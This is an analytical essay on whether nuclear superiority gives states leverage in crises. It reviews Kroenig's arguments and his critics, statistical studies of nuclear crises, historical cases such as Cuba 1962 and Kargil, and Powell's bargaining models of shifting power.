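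Even Glaser calls Kroenig's logic correct, and already well known, wherever one side cannot destroy the other. American leaders saw in the 1950s that their threat of massive retaliation became less believable once the Soviet Union could attack the American homeland. If North Korea could reach the United States with a few warheads, the ability to destroy or intercept most of them would strengthen the American position. Glaser and Steve Fetter concluded in 2016 that damage limitation against China could, at least in theory, make American threats to answer a limited nuclear attack more credible.

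Kroenig takes this as a concession that mutual assured destruction doesn't describe any of America's nuclear relationships today, even the one with Russia. But Glaser says only that this arguably follows from Kroenig's own estimate, in which Russian retaliation destroys 12 American cities. Glaser writes that, by the standard definition, one of the three rivals Kroenig examined (Russia, China and North Korea) has an assured destruction capability, and he evidently means Russia. The two agree only about small arsenals. China's arsenal has more than doubled since they wrote, so they may now agree about fewer cases.

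### A contest that never stopped

Kroenig disputes the theory of the nuclear revolution by arguing that advantages matter even when both sides can retaliate. Keir Lieber, Daryl Press, Brendan Green and Austin Long dispute a premise of the theory, because they doubt that the ability to retaliate was ever secure enough to end the competition. Their argument is easier to defend in one respect, because it does not require leaders to distinguish between degrees of ruin.

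Preble and Ruiz, who reject the case for superiority, describe how it developed. In 2006 Lieber and Press argued that the United States had achieved nuclear primacy or was about to. They did not recommend primacy, and they warned that a rival afraid of an American first strike might act rashly and bring on the war that primacy was supposed to prevent. By 2020, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, they were arguing that nuclear competition is rational and that keeping an advantage serves American interests. Green and Long separately argued that second-strike forces are easier to destroy than the theory of mutual vulnerability assumes, and that competing to threaten them makes strategic sense.

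Wohlstetter had also said that a second-strike force takes constant work to maintain, but these scholars draw a different lesson from this. If better accuracy and sensors can expose a rival's missiles, a state that stops competing cannot be sure that its rival will stop too.

Governments behaved as though superiority could still be won or lost. Kroenig notes that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger worried about losing American superiority in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union had more than ten thousand nuclear weapons. In 1979, when the Soviet total was above twenty thousand, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that the United States should be able to strike Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage from a war. After arms control agreements capped the number of weapons, the United States kept seeking advantages in quality.

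This is good evidence that American officials were not content with mutual vulnerability, but weaker evidence that they were right. Rachel Whitlark, one of Kroenig's reviewers, asks whether leaders act as if superiority matters only because they believe it does. James Goldgeier, who introduced the reviews, suggests that domestic and bureaucratic politics also shaped the arsenals. In a crisis, though, belief alone might still give the stronger side an advantage. If both governments think the balance matters, the weaker one has a reason to give way, whatever would happen in a war.

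### Degrees of ruin

Jervis mainly objects that superiority brings little leverage unless it can save the society that has it. In Goldgeier and colleagues, Glaser explains why a larger attack may not be much worse than a large one. Once tens of nuclear weapons have hit major cities, ports and energy systems, the economy and society may collapse, and further explosions would add little damage. T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College mocks Kroenig's comparison with a game of chicken, in which he expects the driver of the smaller car to swerve first. She asks why a smaller "posthumous bill at the auto shop" should make the driver of the larger car readier to die.

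Kroenig answers that millions of people would survive even a catastrophic war, and that governments have a duty to protect them. He sees no reason for leaders to stop caring about deaths beyond some threshold. He also asks what fixed level of risk leaders would accept past that threshold. It cannot be zero, because both superpowers ran risks at the height of the Cold War.

Kroenig's question about risk is easy to answer with arithmetic. If C stops growing, the limit settles at a low figure above zero and then varies only with G, as Jervis believed. Kroenig's point about survivors is better, but it shows only that C keeps rising, perhaps by too little to affect a crisis. Suppose one side would lose 600 and the other 800. With 10 at stake, their limits are 1.6 percent and 1.2 percent, and no leader can judge the risk of nuclear war that finely. Cutting a loss from 1,000 to 100 would matter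 far more, but Kent's study from the 1960s suggests that such a large cut was not achievable against the Soviet Union. Superiority should therefore bring real leverage over a state with a handful of weapons, but not much over one with hundreds that would survive an attack.

It is also unclear how to decide which side would suffer less. Pegahi imagines a war in which a country of one billion people loses 34 million and a country of 100 million loses 33 million. If we count deaths, the smaller country is superior, even though it loses a third of its people and its enemy loses about 3 percent. Preble and Ruiz object that Kroenig contradicts himself by recommending attacks on weapons and then measuring the result in deaths. This objection fails because a state reduces its own deaths by destroying the enemy's weapons.

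### Why a weaker state would start a crisis

If the weaker side can foresee that it will lose, it should never start a crisis. Yet China began the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, and Pakistan began the 1999 conflict with India at Kargil, in Kashmir. Kroenig admits that both cases go against his theory, but replies that the theory is probabilistic and that his statistics show these cases to be unusual. He also thinks that weaker states often foresee that they would lose and back down at once. That may be true, but disputes that end so early leave little evidence.

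In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) reports that Moscow started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. He takes this as a sign that the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the existing order. But the Soviet arsenal was also much smaller than the American one for the first two decades of the Cold War, which makes the figure awkward for his argument that superiority deters.

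Misjudgment is a better answer. Suppose a weaker state has 50 at stake and would lose 1,000 in a war, so its limit is just under 5 percent. Its stronger opponent has 10 at stake but would lose only 100, so its limit is 9 percent. The weaker state ought to stay out. But if it doesn't know about the opponent's defences, or doesn't believe in them, it will assume that the opponent would also lose 1,000 and will give way at 1 percent. It then starts the crisis expecting to win, and the risk of nuclear war climbs to almost 5 percent before it gives up.

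Kargil shows how hard it can be to judge the nuclear balance. According to Arms Control Wonk, no decision-maker could be confident about who was ahead. Kroenig relied on an estimate that counted fissile material each country could have turned into warheads, whether or not it had done so. Pakistani military leaders generally assumed that India was ahead, while a few Indian analysts suspected the opposite. Pegahi adds that the Pakistani generals who planned the operation do not seem to have thought much about nuclear weapons, in which case a nuclear edge could not have deterred them.

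### Countermeasures

Preble and Ruiz also argue that the other nuclear powers will respond if the United States seeks an advantage, because a force larger than retaliation requires looks like preparation for an attack. They expect everyone to end up less safe. Kroenig replies that the United States has had the largest and most innovative economy of the nuclear age and is better placed than China for an arms race. He also denies that a large American arsenal drives other countries to seek the bomb. He attributes Iran's pursuit of it first to Iraq's use of weapons of mass destruction in the 1980s and later to fear of American and Israeli military power in general.

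Greater wealth matters less if a rival's countermeasures are cheap. A richer state can still lose an arms race if it must spend ten dollars on interceptors for every dollar its rival spends on warheads. China's build-up is a fairly good example of such a countermeasure, if Kristensen and Korda are right that it is meant to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

A rival might also respond by firing its weapons before it loses them. Kroenig calls this a false dilemma, because a state in a crisis has many options besides starting a nuclear war or waiting to be disarmed, and starting a war is the riskiest. This is a good reply about the weaker side, but it doesn't address the leading state's temptation to strike first, which was stronger than the rival's in the example based on Kent and Thaler's measure.

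### Nuclear risk and conventional arms

Kroenig is mainly concerned with risks that governments run on purpose. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) examines the risk from accidents during a conventional war, such as a false warning, a misread map or an attack that damages the enemy's nuclear command system. Waltz thought this danger would let a defender make do with smaller conventional forces. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, finds that it can also force the defender to arm more.

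In his model, the defender first chooses how heavily to arm, which determines *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give way. A war lasts until one side wins or an accident sets off a nuclear exchange. Wars last longest when the two sides are evenly matched, so the risk of an accident is greatest when *p* is near one half.

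The defender has to meet two conditions to deter the challenger. The challenger must expect to do badly in a war, and it must also believe that the defender would fight. Let V be the value of whatever is in dispute, *k* the cost of fighting per unit of time, *n* the rate of nuclear accidents and N the loss in a nuclear exchange. If we set the speed at which conventional wars end to 1, the conditions are:

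- The challenger prefers peace if *p* is at least V/(*k* + *n*N), using the challenger's values.
- The defender is willing to fight if *p* is at least 1 − V/(*k* + *n*N), using the defender's values.

The defender must arm to the higher of the two levels. More nuclear risk lowers the first, because war becomes worse for the challenger. It raises the second, because war becomes worse for the defender too. The table shows both levels when *k* is 20 and N is 1,000 for each side:

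| Value to both sides (V) | Accident rate (*n*) | *p* needed to put off the challenger | *p* needed to make the defender willing to fight | *p* needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.005 | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| 8 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.005 | 32% | 68% | 68% |

Nuclear risk partly substitutes for conventional forces when both sides value the prize highly. If neither values it much, the risk makes the defender's promise less believable, and the defender needs a better chance of winning to compensate. Schram gives West Germany as an example of a highly valued prize, and suggests that many Cold War crises outside Europe were over less valued ones.

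By the same formulas, a damage-limiting edge is useful when the rival doubts that the defender would fight. If the defender cuts its own nuclear loss from 1,000 to 100 in the last row, the *p* it needs falls from 68 to 61 percent. The same cut changes nothing in the second row, because the challenger's calculation sets the requirement there. This is awkward for supporters of superiority, since West Germany was the ally they most often had in mind, and Schram puts it among the cases where the defender's willingness to fight was not the problem. They could answer that he overrates how much an American president would have risked for West Germany.

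Schram's model also supports conventional superiority. With an accident rate of 0.005, an evenly matched war has about a 1 in 800 chance of turning nuclear, but this falls to about 1 in 2,200 if the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning. He uses this logic to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to crush the Hungarian revolution of 1956 in eight days, when fear of a clash with the West might have led it to show restraint. But the result depends on the assumptions that only the defender can arm and that a faster or heavier attack does not make accidents more likely. A quick campaign that hits air bases with a probable nuclear role, as India's did in 2025, could be more dangerous than a slow one that leaves them alone.

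### Superiority in American policy

Kroenig served on the 12-member congressional commission that called in 2023 for a larger or different nuclear force. The commission wanted the United States to be able to deter Russia and China together, reassure its allies and achieve its objectives if deterrence failed. It recommended buying more missile submarines, B-21 bombers and nuclear cruise missiles than the government had planned. Preble and Ruiz see the influence of superiority theory here, and complain that the commission was vague about how large a force would be enough.

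Even someone who cared only about retaliation could want more warheads, since fewer would survive if two rivals attacked at once. The commission moved closer to the superiority view when it asked for forces that could achieve American objectives if deterrence failed.

Preble and Ruiz also count Colby as a believer in superiority because, in their reading, his 2021 book, *The Strategy of Denial*, relies on nuclear superiority to back up a conventional defence of Asia. His 2026 statements only partly fit that description. *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy* (Colby, 2026), delivered to the Senate in March, presents the new National Defense Strategy as an expression of President Trump's "peace through strength" approach. But in his May speech at the National War College, Colby said that Americans could no longer assume outright military superiority.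 He called escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of fighting, "not realistically attainable" against a nuclear-armed major power at a believable cost and risk.

Colby wants what he calls "favorable escalation management". American and allied forces would stop the enemy from seizing and holding an ally's key territory, and the enemy would then have to accept failure or risk escalating. If the defence failed, the United States would face that choice instead. Colby distrusts strategies based mainly on punishment, because a contest over who can bear more pain favours the side with more at stake, which will often be the opponent. He therefore agrees with Jervis about resolve and with the supporters of superiority about the value of a military advantage, but he wants that advantage on the battlefield where the ally is under attack.

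His department's nuclear plans are harder to interpret. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon will not update the review, which sets out American nuclear policy, and it is unclear whether it will deploy more warheads or nuclear-armed bombers. Preble and Ruiz see signs of a bid for escalation dominance in Golden Dome, the lack of arms control and a modernisation programme costing at least $1.7 trillion. Colby called such dominance unattainable a month after their paper appeared.

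### Who holds the edge, and who can see it

Superiority theory predicts that when one side gains an edge, the weaker side will yield. For example, if the leading state would lose only a tenth as much as its rival in a nuclear war, the rival should give way unless it has more than ten times as much at stake in the dispute as the leader.

Kroenig argues that obvious superiority may be more stable than parity, because evenly matched states are more likely to disagree about who would prevail and so fail to reach a settlement. But the rival has to be able to see the edge, since a secret advantage gives it no reason to yield. This is a problem for any capability that works only while it is secret, because revealing it would help the rival counter it.

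Kroenig also thinks that the effect of an edge depends on what its holder wants, and that new technology rarely changes a state's aims. He expects the United States and its allies to use new weapons to protect an international order that suits them, and finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" them attacking Russia or China. They did not do so when they were militarily dominant after the Cold War. If Russia or China gained the edge, he would expect them to use it against vulnerable American allies, in a regional war that could turn nuclear. His argument therefore supports American superiority, not superiority for whichever state gains the edge.

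A rival also has to believe that the leading state will be satisfied with what it has. Kroenig himself writes that the United States used its dominance after the Cold War to "deepen and expand" its order, and that Russia resents the spread of American alliances up to its borders. Russia may not see this as the behaviour of a state that wants to keep things as they are. Kroenig also writes that greater power can lead to greater ambition. If that is true of the United States as well, its rivals have less reason to trust its restraint as its edge grows.

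## Does nuclear advantage win crises?

Superiority theory predicts that the better-armed state will usually get its way in a crisis between two nuclear powers, while the theory of mutual vulnerability predicts no such pattern once both sides can retaliate. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies on this question that seemed to contradict each other.

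### Two studies from 2013

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001, using the International Crisis Behavior dataset. Some crises involved more than two nuclear powers, so he divided them into 26 pairs of opponents. He counted the state with the larger arsenal in each pair as superior, and a state as a winner if it achieved its basic goals. Superior states won 53 percent of the time (about 14 of the 26 pairs) and inferior states 15 percent (about 4). In most of the others, neither side achieved its goals. The link remained when Kroenig controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes.

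Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied compellence using a dataset of threats in which one state demanded a change in the status quo and backed the demand with military force. The dataset contains 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. Success depended much more on whether the state made a show of force during the crisis.

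According to Preble and Ruiz, the later book, published in 2017, found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. These rates alone don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear powers may demand more.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
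| Question | Does the better-armed of two nuclear powers win? | Do nuclear weapons help a state to compel? |
| Cases | 20 crises (26 pairs), 1946–2001 | 210 threats, 1918–2001 |
| Nuclear measure | Which state had the larger arsenal | Whether the state had nuclear weapons |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in |
| Result | 53% for superior states, 15% for inferior ones | No advantage for nuclear-armed states |

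The two results are compatible, because nuclear weapons might be useless for extracting concessions from Vietnam or Argentina and still help the stronger of two nuclear powers hold its ground against the other.

### The authors' exchange

The authors themselves thought their findings conflicted, and they argued about them in March 2013 on *The Duck of Minerva*, a blog about world politics. Kroenig (2013) opened by calling his rivals' results "nothing short of bizarre". He objected that almost nothing in their data predicted success, and that weak states did better than strong ones in some versions of the analysis. By his count, nuclear weapons significantly hurt the threatening state's chances in 10 of 29 versions. He concluded that the dataset was faulty and that nobody should use it.

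Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that scholars should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are welcome. They added that a weak state has good reasons to resist a strong one, since giving in would harm its reputation and its leaders' standing at home. Kroenig objected that strong states have reputations and domestic politics too. A reader of the blog suggested a simpler explanation, that a weak state will have a good record if it makes threats only when it expects to succeed, even though its weakness does not help it. Kroenig rejected this because Sechser and Fuhrmann had reported a test that ruled it out, but another reader pointed out that such effects are very hard to rule out without an experiment.

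Sechser and Fuhrmann's own criticisms were more damaging. Kroenig had counted each pair of states twice, so the Cuban missile crisis appeared once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. They compared this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig (2013) answered that this was standard practice, because both sides in a crisis can achieve their goals, or neither can. He also said that the pattern was visible without the double counting. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state did in 20 percent.

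The treatment of allies matters more. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France together. Kroenig treated this as three separate pairs. The Soviet arsenal was smaller than the American one but larger than the British and French ones, so two of the three pairs counted as victories for nuclear superiority. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that the effect of superiority disappears if allies' arsenals are counted together.

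Kroenig called it unreasonable to credit Britain and France with American nuclear weapons, citing the Suez crisis of 1956. The two countries attacked Egypt without telling the United States, which then pressed them to withdraw. He is right about Suez, but the three allies were on the same side over Berlin. Scholars would do better to decide for each crisis whether a state had the backing of an ally's nuclear weapons.

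Berlin alone makes a large difference. If no pair had two winners, the superior side won 14 of the 18 pairs that had a winner. If each result were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would come up about 3 times in 100. If we count the Soviet Union as inferior to Britain and France over Berlin because America backed them, the split becomes 12 to 6, and coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven about 24 times in 100.

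### Superiority or survivability?

Three Harvard researchers, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), then reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability not Superiority*. They first discussed an error in his analysis that Sechser and Fuhrmann had also found. Because his doubled observations were not independent, Kroenig had told his software to treat each pair as a group. But the variable that identified the groups was corrupted, so the software used 17 groups instead of 26.

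In the original study, the chance of seeing a link that strong if superiority had no effect was about 0.3 percent. Correcting the groups raised it to 3.9 percent. A further correction, designed for data with few groups, raised it to 7.2 percent, above the 5 percent limit Kroenig used.

A p-value of 7.2 percent is still some evidence that superiority helps, since the 5 percent threshold is only a convention. The result's dependence on individual cases is more worrying. Even with the more lenient correction, leaving out the Afghan crisis of 1979 raised the p-value above 5 percent, and so did leaving out Britain and France. Kroenig had said that his findings held without states protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

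Higgins and her colleagues also disputed some of Kroenig's cases. His data included France in 1961 with an arsenal of zero. They also included Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967, although the CIA director had said shortly before the war that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. The data recorded an American victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964, when the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, but neither superpower made a demand of the other.

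The Harvard researchers found that a different feature of the arsenals, an assured second-strike capability, did predict success in many versions of the analysis. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

This finding only partly fits the theory of mutual vulnerability. Second-strike capability can explain who wins only when one side has it and the other doesn't. The side that has it would usually suffer much less in a war, so superiority theory also expects it to win. The finding is better evidence against measuring advantage by counting warheads than against the idea that an advantage helps.

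Counting warheads is a poor way to measure superiority because it ignores how many weapons would survive an attack and treats a lead of two warheads like a lead of two thousand. Preble and Ruiz cite David Logan's 2022 article, *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, in support of the view that warhead counts are inadequate. If leaders act on what they believe about the balance, a count made decades later may not measure what influenced them. Higgins and colleagues found that the simple link between superiority and victory was significant only if India was assumed to be ahead of Pakistan, but estimates of the two arsenals overlap.

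### How Cuba ended

Because there are so few crises, the details of each one matter a lot. Preble and Ruiz examine four that Kroenig discusses in his 2018 book and reject his interpretation of all four.

The Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to shift the nuclear balance in its favor, and removed them after a confrontation with the United States. Kroenig sees this as a victory for the stronger side. He quotes Douglas Dillon, President Kennedy's treasury secretary, who said that American nuclear preponderance was "what made the Russians back off". He also quotes General Curtis LeMay, who claimed that superiority had emboldened American officials.

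Preble and Ruiz rely on Kennedy's own words. On 16 October he told his advisers that the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me". The United States thought there were about two dozen missiles there.

The crisis ended in a trade of American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy thought the exchange would look fair to "any other rational man", but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned that allies would lose faith in American protection. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to offer the trade privately to the Soviet ambassador, and kept it secret even from Vice President Johnson. Dillon didn't know about it either, so he is a poor witness to why the Soviets backed off. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also got an American promise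 not to invade Cuba, and wrote in a private note that he had achieved his goal.

The United States got what it most wanted in exchange for obsolete missiles it had already considered removing. The outcome was closer to an American victory than Preble and Ruiz allow, but it wasn't the one-sided Soviet retreat that Americans heard about for decades.

Kennedy's fear is good evidence that superiority did not make him bold. It is weaker evidence about whether inferiority frightened Khrushchev, which matters because superiority theory depends on the weaker side being more afraid. Even if Khrushchev was more afraid, he also had to fear a conventional invasion of Cuba, so his retreat doesn't show how much nuclear weapons mattered.

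Preble and Ruiz also describe how both leaders nearly lost control of the crisis. On 27 October American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain thought that war had begun and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and refused his consent. Kroenig's theory already includes the risk of losing control, although Preble and Ruiz take the incident as a risk that superiority theory can't address. The incident shows how dangerous it is to compete by running that risk, even for the side with the larger arsenal.

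### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed 31 people. China meant the attack as a warning, but the Soviet Union saw it as aggression. Fighting spread along the border, and the Soviets began to threaten a nuclear attack, partly through radio broadcasts in Mandarin. In August a KGB officer in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

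China had been resisting talks. On 27 August the CIA director, Richard Helms, revealed that the Soviets had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such a strike. Two weeks later the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport and agreed to negotiate. Kroenig calls this "a rare case of successful nuclear compellence."

Preble and Ruiz reply that China negotiated but conceded nothing. China tested two nuclear devices that September, and the border disputes were not fully settled until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also argue that the Soviet threats convinced China only after Helms confirmed them. One Soviet general doubted that a few nuclear weapons could defeat a country of China's size.

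They go too far when they conclude that the Soviets did not make China do anything it was not already inclined to do, because they also say that China had resisted talks. A fair reading is that the threats won a small concession. Helms's part in this doesn't remove the effect of superiority either. His news was frightening because the Soviet Union could carry out the attack.

But the threats also made Chinese leaders so afraid of an attack that they had left Beijing by mid-October. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators might carry nuclear weapons. On 18 October, China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The theory of mutual vulnerability predicts this reaction from a weak state that expects to lose its weapons.

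### October 1973 and Kargil

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and towards the end of the war the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Kroenig says the United States had nearly twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and that its weapons were more accurate and reliable. He says the United States achieved its major goal of deterring Soviet intervention and also persuaded Israel to carry out the ceasefire promptly.

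Preble and Ruiz answer that this was mainly a war between Israel and its neighbours. They trace the American alert to CIA reports, which later research found to be wrong, that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt. They doubt that the Soviet Union would have risked a direct clash over Egypt and Syria, whatever the nuclear balance. One of their reasons is that the Brezhnev Doctrine, which claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, did not cover these two states. This reason is weak, because a government can send troops without a doctrine that requires it.

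Still, Kroenig's reading requires evidence from Moscow that Soviet leaders would have intervened if the arsenals had been equal. His point about Israel doesn't support that reading, because an American lead over the Soviet Union can't explain why an American partner agreed to stop fighting.

The Kargil crisis of 1999 is even weaker evidence. Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and India drove them back with conventional attacks while foreign governments condemned Pakistan. Kroenig relies on statements by India's defence minister, George Fernandes, and its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, who he says had nothing to gain by appealing to Indian superiority.

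Preble and Ruiz notice a double standard here. Six of Kennedy's former officials wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not decided the Cuban crisis. Kroenig discounts their account because they were also attacking President Reagan's military build-up. Researchers can check that account against recordings and memos from 1962, but many Indian and Pakistani records on Kargil remain secret. India's army chief at the time described Kargil as a limited war "under the nuclear shadow", which suggests caution on both sides more than Indian leverage. Since nobody could be sure who was ahead, Kargil probably shouldn't count as evidence for either theory.

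Preble and Ruiz conclude more broadly that each crisis was unique and can't support general laws. If so, history can't support their own general claim that superiority is "strategically inert" either. Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue more usefully in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that nuclear crises follow several different logics, which is why findings change with the choice of cases, codings and statistical models. An average across all crises may then be a poor description of any of them.

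### The crises that never happened

A deeper problem is that states choose which crises to enter. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that both camps have neglected this. If a state can see a crisis coming and expects to lose, it can give way early. The states that stay in are therefore well matched in commitment and capability, and nobody can predict the winner.

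Studying only crises could hide much of the effect of nuclear superiority, because superiority can settle disputes before they become crises. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, one state would lose 100 units of value in a nuclear war and its rival would lose 1,000. The stronger state has 10 units at stake each time, so it will accept about a 9 percent risk of nuclear war. In 80 of the disputes the rival also has 10 units at stake, so it will accept only about a 1 percent risk and gives way before a crisis begins. In the other 20 it has 100 units at stake, so it too will accept about a 9 percent risk, and it stands firm. A researcher who studied only those 20 crises would find the sides evenly matched and conclude that superiority was worthless, although it had settled the other 80 disputes.

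A finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence against the claim that superiority wins crises. But the supposed 80 quiet victories can't count as evidence for it unless somebody finds traces of them. Selection can also bias results the other way, for instance if stronger states mostly pick disputes they are sure to win. Threats that surprise the target, which Downes and Glaser treat separately, should be more informative because the target had no chance to stay out of the crisis.

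The same difficulty affects the distinction between deterring and compelling. Successful deterrence usually leaves no crisis to study, so neither of the 2013 studies could measure it well. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied only demands for change. Kroenig replied that the line is often unclear. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was compelling the Soviet Union if the missiles counted as part of the status quo, and deterring it otherwise. He therefore included every serious confrontation between nuclear powers. This mixes cases in which the stronger state wanted something new with cases in which it was defending what it had, and superiority might help with one and not the other.

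### What would settle the question

More nuclear crises won't soon settle whether the superior side tends to win. If it really wins 60 percent of the crises that have a winner, researchers would need nearly 200 such crises to have a good chance of telling this apart from an even split. Kroenig found 20 crises in 55 years, and at that rate collecting enough would take more than five centuries.

The record is also too short for governments to learn much from it. Preble and Ruiz cite the political scientist Alexandre Debs, who argues that American leaders had little evidence of what worked and pursued superiority partly because it was the accepted sign of competent policy.

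Records from the weaker side would help more. They would strongly support superiority theory if they showed that Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani leaders dropped a planned challenge because they expected their country to suffer more than its opponent in a nuclear war. They would weaken the theory if they showed that those leaders rarely discussed the nuclear balance, or thought that a handful of surviving weapons made them safe. Researchers would have to study challenges that leaders considered and abandoned as well as famous crises.

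A second test would follow one pair of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, as the nuclear balance between them changed. The American lead was enormous in the early 1950s and had largely disappeared by the end of the 1960s, while the quarrel over Berlin lasted for most of that period. If superiority matters, Soviet leaders should have taken more risks over similar stakes as their forces became harder to destroy. Historians would need to judge the risks and outcomes without looking at the arsenals, and to record what each government believed about the balance at the time.

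## Does a growing advantage make the weaker side strike early?

The statistical studies of nuclear crises compare two arsenals at a single moment, but a state usually takes months or years to gain a technological edge. The period when it is pulling ahead may be more dangerous than the period afterward, because its rival has a reason to attack before the advantage is established. Once established, the advantage could deter the rival.

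### Power and benefits

Scholars have long disagreed about whether war is less likely when states are equally strong or when one is much stronger. Some held that an even balance restrains all states. Others, including the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, held that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting and that a weak one would be foolish to resist. Statistical studies have supported each view, and some found no relation between the balance of power and war.

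Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that a shift in power has two opposite effects on the risk of war. The weaker state becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, but the stronger state demands more. In his model, two states bargain over territory and can attack if they dislike the offers. The risk of war in the model depends on the gap between each side's chance of winning a war (the distribution of power) and what each side already has (the distribution of benefits).

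Suppose two states share 100 units equally, and each would lose 10 units by fighting a war. If they are equally strong, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and prefers to keep its 50. Now the balance of power shifts to 80–20. The stronger side expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it will demand a new settlement. The weaker side expects only 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 would be better for both than a war. If both know all these figures, the weaker side can avoid war by handing over 20 units.

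War becomes possible when the weaker side doesn't know how costly the stronger side would find it. In Powell's worked case, each side's cost could be anything from 0 to 100 units, with every value equally likely. If the weaker side concedes nothing after the shift, the stronger side attacks when its cost is below 30, which has a 30 percent chance. A weaker side whose own cost is below 40 will take that chance. One whose cost is 60 will hand over 10 units, which cuts the risk to 20 percent. Averaged over all possible costs, the risk of war is 21 percent. If *g* is the gap between power and benefits, written as a fraction, the general formula is

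Risk of war = *g* − *g*²

until the gap reaches one half. Beyond that, the risk stays at 25 percent.

| Power | Benefits | Gap | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 0 | 0% |
| 80–20 | 80–20 | 0 | 0% |
| 60–40 | 50–50 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 80–20 | 50–50 | 0.3 | 21% |
| 50–50 | 80–20 | 0.3 | 21% |

So neither parity nor preponderance is safe in itself. A state with most of the power and most of the benefits has little to gain by fighting, and its rival has little hope of taking anything back. Two equally strong states are in danger of war if one still has the larger share of the benefits that it won when it was stronger. The percentages depend on Powell's assumption about costs, but the finding that the risk is zero when power matches benefits holds under much more general conditions.

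This only partly supports the case for superiority. An old advantage that everyone has adjusted to may well be stable, as supporters of superiority say, but a state that gains a new one makes new demands, and in Powell's model the newly stronger state attacks. Supporters of mutual vulnerability can point to his finding that there is no war if the gap is smaller than the least damage a war might do to either side. If both sides are sure that a war would ruin them, the gap can be very wide without leading to war.

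Power is fixed in this model, so it can't tell us whether a state would attack because it expects to fall behind.

### Striking before the balance moves

Take the two equal states again, and suppose both know that the balance will move to 80–20 in the next period. Suppose also that the result of a war is permanent, so a war now is worth an average of 40 per period to the declining side. If the declining side waits, the most it can get in the present period is all 100 units. Later the rising side can push it down to the 10 it would get by fighting from a position of weakness. Over the present period and *n* later ones, the totals are:

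- War now: 40 + 40*n*
- Peace: 100 + 10*n*

A declining state that cares about more than two later periods should attack, even if its rival offers it everything today, because war is worth more to it than the offer.

The rising side might not bargain so hard. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining between patient states breaks down, whichever side bargains better, when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is 20 and the shift is 30, because the rising side's expected gain from war goes from 40 to 70. The rising side will never settle for less than the 70 it could get by fighting, so the declining side can hope for at most 30 in each later period. Even if it gets 30, fighting now gives it more in total when there are more than six later periods.

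The same sums for other shifts, all starting from 50–50, show how much the size matters:

| Later balance of power | Size of shift | War pays if the rising side takes all it can | War pays if the rising side takes as little as it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 10 | After more than 6 later periods | Never |
| 70–30 | 20 | After more than 3 | Never |
| 80–20 | 30 | After more than 2 | After more than 6 |
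| 90–10 | 40 | After more than 1.5 | After more than 3 |

The speed of the shift also matters, because a slower one gives the rising side more time to compensate its rival. If the move to 80–20 takes three periods, the rising side can hand over up to 100 units in each. Under the milder bargaining, war is then worthwhile only if more than 18 periods follow. By this reasoning, a technological lead that arrives within a year is more dangerous than the same lead built up over a decade.

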